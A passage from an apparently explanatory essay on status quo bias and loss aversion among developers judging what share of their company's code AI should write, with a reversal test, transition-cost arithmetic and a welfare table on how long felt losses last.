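1. Ask the developer whether raising the share to 60 percent would have bad consequences overall. The developer says yes.
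2. Ask whether lowering it to 10 percent would also have bad consequences overall.
3. If the answer is yes again, the developer is treating 30 percent as better than the alternatives on either side. Ask why.
4. If the developer has no good reason, suspect status quo bias.

The reasoning is that a quantity like this can take many values, and only a few of them can be better than the values close to them, so it would be a coincidence if the company had landed on one.

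A developer who would welcome a cut to 10 percent shows no sign of status quo bias, although they could be wrong for other reasons. The test also doesn't apply to someone who says only that more AI would be bad for them personally, because it concerns overall consequences. It is most useful for a developer who likes the present tools and thinks that any more would be too much. That developer may have a good answer, such as that 30 percent is as much AI-written code as the team can review properly. The company could check this by adding reviewers and seeing whether quality fell at a higher share.

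Another good answer is that any change costs money. Suppose moving from a 30 percent share to 50 percent would bring a benefit of $20,000 a year per developer, but retraining and reorganising would cost a total of $100,000 per developer. If the new system would be obsolete in five years, the benefit is worth about $87,000 today at 5 percent interest, so the company should stay at 30 percent. If the system would last 15 years, the benefit is worth about $208,000 and the company should switch. Going down to 10 percent would also cost money, so a developer could reasonably oppose both changes without thinking that 30 percent is ideal.

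To see whether transition costs are the real reason, we could ask the developer what share they would choose for a new company with no staff or code. If they choose 50 percent, they object to the cost of changing, which the company can estimate. If they choose 30 percent, they still have to explain that preference.

Repeating the question as AI's share of the code changes would also help. Suppose a developer thought 10 percent was ideal when AI wrote 10 percent of the code, and thinks 30 percent is ideal now that it writes 30 percent. They may have learned that AI is better than they expected. But if their ideal always matches the current share, status quo bias becomes a more likely explanation.

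### Is loss aversion itself a mistake?

A developer could pass every test of judgement and still give losses more weight than equal gains. Economists disagree about whether this is an error. *The Welfare Economics of Reference Dependence* (Reck and Seibold, 2026) shows that the answer changes which effects of a policy count towards people's welfare. If loss aversion is a bias, a government should consider only what people end up with, but if it is a genuine preference, the government should also count the extra weight they give to losses.

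Loss aversion arguably should count, because a felt loss is unpleasant, and unpleasant experiences are real harms even when nobody loses money. People also organise their lives around what they expect. A developer who bought a house on a salary of $180,000 may have to sell it if their pay falls to $160,000, while an unexpected raise to $200,000 would not require them to do anything. Some of the extra weight people give to losses may therefore reflect practical harm.

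The argument for giving the sense of loss less weight is that it may not last, and people tend to overestimate how bad it will be. Suppose the developer's pay falls by $20,000 a year for 15 years. With the usual values, the lost income counts for 20 points a year and the sense of loss starts at 40. The table does not account for interest.

| What we count | Total cost in points |
|---|---|
| Lost income only | 300 |
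| Lost income and a sense of loss that halves every year | 380 |
| Lost income and a sense of loss that never fades | 900 |

If the feeling of loss halves every year, the right figure is 380 for someone who thinks felt losses matter and 300 for someone who thinks they don't, so the two sides of the philosophical argument are only 80 points apart. A developer who fights the pay cut as if it were a 900-point loss is making a much larger mistake, because they misjudge how long they will feel the loss. The 900 figure would be correct if the feeling never faded.

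A problem with counting felt losses is that it gives the most protection to people who expected the most. Suppose AI lowers the developer's income by $20,000 a year and saves the same amount for a small business owner who earns $40,000 and pays for software. At first the developer loses 60 points and the owner gains only 40, so the change seems to do more harm than good. Once both are used to their new incomes, the loss and the gain are 20 points each. If we also account for an extra dollar mattering more to someone who earns $40,000, the owner gains more than the developer loses.

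It also matters who sets the expectations. In an earlier version of their paper, Reck and Seibold found that lowering people's reference points generally improves their welfare, as long as it has no harmful side effects. An employer could use this finding to justify telling staff for years that AI will reduce their pay, so that the cut would hurt less when it came. But the warnings would also hurt, and staff who believed them might accept a cut they could have prevented.
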